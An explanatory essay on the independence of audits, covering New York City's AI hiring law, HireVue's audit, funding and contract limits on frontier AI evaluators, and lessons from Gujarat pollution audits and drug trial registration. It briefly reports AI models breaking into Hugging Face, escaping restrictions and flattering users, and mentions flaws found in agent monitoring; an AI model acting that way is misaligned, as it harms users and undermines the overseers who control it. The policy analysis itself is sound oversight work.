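In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency.

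Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency had little technical expertise and often didn't use the help available from the city's technology office. The agency also received very few complaints, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know whether software played a part or whether the law covered it. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore miss most violations.

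Enforcement may now become stricter. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. DLA Piper suggests that employers prepare by having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing audits. The privilege would also help keep any faults secret.

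Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test but also to show the court only the favorable results.

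### HireVue's "representative use case"

Vendors also commission audits that no law requires. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires and describes the steps HireVue was taking to address the findings.

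When HireVue published the audit results in January 2021, it emphasized the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company clarified that this was not a comprehensive audit of its algorithms. Alex Engler, a policy researcher, accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit, which its chief executive denied, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Liz O'Sullivan, who had cofounded a company that monitors AI for bias, complained in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing material.

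HireVue replied that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a representative use that overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take. This was a reasonable place to start, since auditing every product at once would be slow and expensive, but the vendor helped decide what counted as representative. An experienced worker applying for a senior job could easily have assumed from the announcement that the audit covered people like her. The scope was on the first page of ORCAA's report, so the omission was mainly in the publicity. HireVue, ORCAA and Engler all agreed that the industry needed common standards.

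### Who tests the most capable models

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. The rest came from a fairly small set of outside organizations that appear in several developers' cards. Developers sometimes fund the organizations that help evaluate them, and most of the other funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

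An automated quiz and a study lasting several weeks each count as one evaluation, so 68% is not the share of the work or of the important findings. The count also includes only evaluations that developers chose to cite. A reader who sees "external" in a system card may assume more independence than there is, although an internal test can be excellent and an evaluator can be honest about a company that funds it.

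Evaluation reports rarely help readers find out who set the scope. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports published by developers and outside organizations between 2023 and 2025. A report got 0 for omitting a subject, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it comprehensively.

| What the report explains | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limits of the evaluation | 1.30 |
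| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| Who chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about how evaluators were chosen and paid, and all three were developers' own papers, from Cohere and Google. The seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute) all scored zero for this information. A zero means that readers have to look for it elsewhere. It isn't evidence of a conflict of interest, since even the government institute, which has no obvious need for a developer's money, scored zero.

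### What the contract controls

Outsiders who need more than the public version of a model usually need the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Charnock and colleagues describe two recent visits by outside evaluators, which give some idea of what such terms can cover. In March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents that its staff use. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

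| Term | What it can limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which models and records the evaluator can examine | At OpenAI, the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
| Time | How long the evaluator has, and how soon before release | One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. The OpenAI team had six days on site |
| Topics | Which risks and systems the evaluator can study | The Anthropic visit covered only some of its monitoring systems |
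| Publication | What the evaluator can tell the public | Charnock and colleagues propose that developers may redact sensitive details but not unfavorable findings |

Limiting the topics an evaluation covers can make a criterion disappear even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer hires a laboratory to test whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons. While testing, someone at the laboratory notices that the chatbot discourages lonely users from seeing their friends. The contract doesn't cover this, and a confidentiality clause stops the laboratory from publishing it. The developer then truthfully reports in its system card that an outside evaluation found no serious problem with biological weapons.

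The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Such rules make it easier to trust an evaluator's answer, but a contract can still limit an evaluator with full access and a fixed fee to one question.

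Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, which would bring emotional dependence into an auditor's scope. Energy use and the pay of data workers aren't on the list. Several coauthors work for organizations that already evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These coauthors would gain from more auditing, but they also know the obstacles better than most people.

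Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "retain" an outsider for their yearly compliance audit, which suggests that developers choose and pay the auditor, as employers do in New York. The audit also seems to depend heavily on the developer's own documents. An auditor can confirm that a safety framework exists and includes the required parts, but a developer that lists few risks may comply as fully as one that lists many.

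### Findings without a public response

A developer may do nothing about a serious problem even after an evaluator with good access finds it and publishes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines 449 evaluation reports published by governments, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. Its researchers classified 179 findings as significant risks, and 154 of these (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

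A response counted only if the company itself publicly described a specific change and credited the finding. OpenAI's update after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would not count if only SecureBio had described it. Companies may well have fixed some of the 154 problems quietly to avoid bad publicity or helping attackers. Outsiders usually can't tell whether developers ignored a serious finding, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored 86% of them. This uncertainty also makes it hard to know whether more outside testing would make products safer.

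### Auditors in Gujarat

The research on AI audits consists of counts and interviews, so it can't establish that auditors report differently when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that could test this, because it changed the arrangement for some factories and not for others.

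Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians returned to some factories unannounced to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

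Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors don't fully explain the improvement.

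The factories under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

A hypothetical example shows why the old arrangement rewarded lying. An auditor earns 100 a year from a factory and hopes to keep it as a client for five years. If an honest bad report has a 60% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor 0.6 × 500 = 300 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of discovery and discovery costs 2,000, lying costs only 100 on average. With random assignment, an honest report doesn't lose the auditor a client, so even a small chance of discovery makes honesty the better choice.

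The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

New York's hiring audits are similar enough that the lesson probably applies. Impact ratios come from a fixed formula, so a second auditor with the same records should get the same number. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers support, and repeat some of the audits. This would address auditors who pick convenient rows of data, but it would not cover employers that declare themselves exempt.

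The lesson is harder to apply to the most capable models. A factory's emissions can be measured in physical units and compared with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. If two evaluators disagree about such a risk, a repeat test may not show which is wrong, so a regulator couldn't safely tie their pay to accuracy. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed even about whether a single answer to a distressed user was acceptable.

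Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Very few organizations have the skills and security to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and sending one of them to study emotional dependence would be a waste. Random assignment works better for tests that many firms can run, such as trying to extract account data from the bank's chatbot.

Gujarat's auditors lied about pollutants that the state had already told them to measure. The reform made them report more honestly but didn't change the list of pollutants. A central fund for AI auditors would likewise make it safer to report a bad result, but someone would still have to decide whether to test for dependence.

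### Changed outcomes in drug trials

Researchers have measured selective reporting in medicine. A drug trial usually has a primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within a year. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the original plans of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Researchers were also more likely to report an outcome fully when it was statistically significant.

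Who pays for a study can also affect its results. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. A drug appeared about a third more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, the gap can't be explained simply by companies paying for trials of better drugs. Unpublished trials explained much of the gap.

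The main remedy is registration, in which researchers publicly state the outcomes they will measure before they have results. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration became standard for these trials around 2000, and only two of the 25 later trials reported such a benefit. Ordinary care and other factors also changed, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Oostrom also found that the sponsor's advantage shrank as registration requirements came in.

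Registering a trial's outcomes in advance doesn't work if nobody checks the published report against them. A team led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered or planned outcomes and found that only nine had reported them correctly.

An AI developer could register its tests, metrics and thresholds before it evaluates a new model. If it registered tests in six dialects and published only an average, readers would notice that the separate results were missing. OpenAI would have had more trouble explaining its 2025 update that flattered users if it had promised beforehand to hold back any version that testers found slightly off. In Dye's theory, companies can stay silent because buyers are unsure whether a result exists. Registration would reduce that uncertainty.

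But a drug stays the same during a trial, while a developer tests hundreds of versions of a model and changes it in response to the results. Registering every test would be impractical, so the rule would have to apply to a late version. The developer could then run the tests privately first and register only those it expected to pass. Unexpected dangers also appear during testing, and a fixed plan shouldn't stop anyone from investigating them. Drug researchers deal with this by labeling unplanned results as exploratory, and AI developers could do the same.

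### Access in return for cooperation

Developers can reply that outsiders learn more when the company wants them there. During METR's visit to Anthropic, for example, a METR employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, which no one could have found by typing questions into the public chatbot. New York's auditors, by contrast, sometimes struggled to get basic data from reluctant vendors. A company that feels under attack may hand over only what the law requires, and an auditor who doesn't know how its systems fit together may not know what to ask for.

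The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that this work be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. Their proposal focuses on how developers control and monitor their own AI agents, and on whether models behave as intended. These priorities are sensible after several models escaped their restrictions, and the researchers would like the scope to widen later. For now, the deepest access would go to people studying risks that the developers already take seriously.

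Like the auditors in Gujarat, an evaluator who needs another invitation depends on the organization it examines. Even if the developer doesn't pay it, the evaluator could lose access to the models, data and staff it needs for its research. It can protect that access without lying, by describing a fault more gently or not asking about a topic that would embarrass the developer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about visitors finding improprieties that create legal or reputational risks.

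Publishing the evidence behind a conclusion would help. Cotra argues that if evaluators explain their methods and data, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. But readers can judge evidence only on the questions the evaluator was able to ask.

US inspectors have a legal right of access to banks, nuclear plants and meat producers, whether or not they are invited, and those companies still have reasons to cooperate with them. A similar right to close access would let AI evaluators study topics a developer doesn't welcome without risking their future access, although lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies and how to protect trade secrets. Meanwhile, developers could publish the terms of their existing contracts with evaluators, minus the security details, so that readers of a system card would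 know which topics the evaluator was not free to examine.
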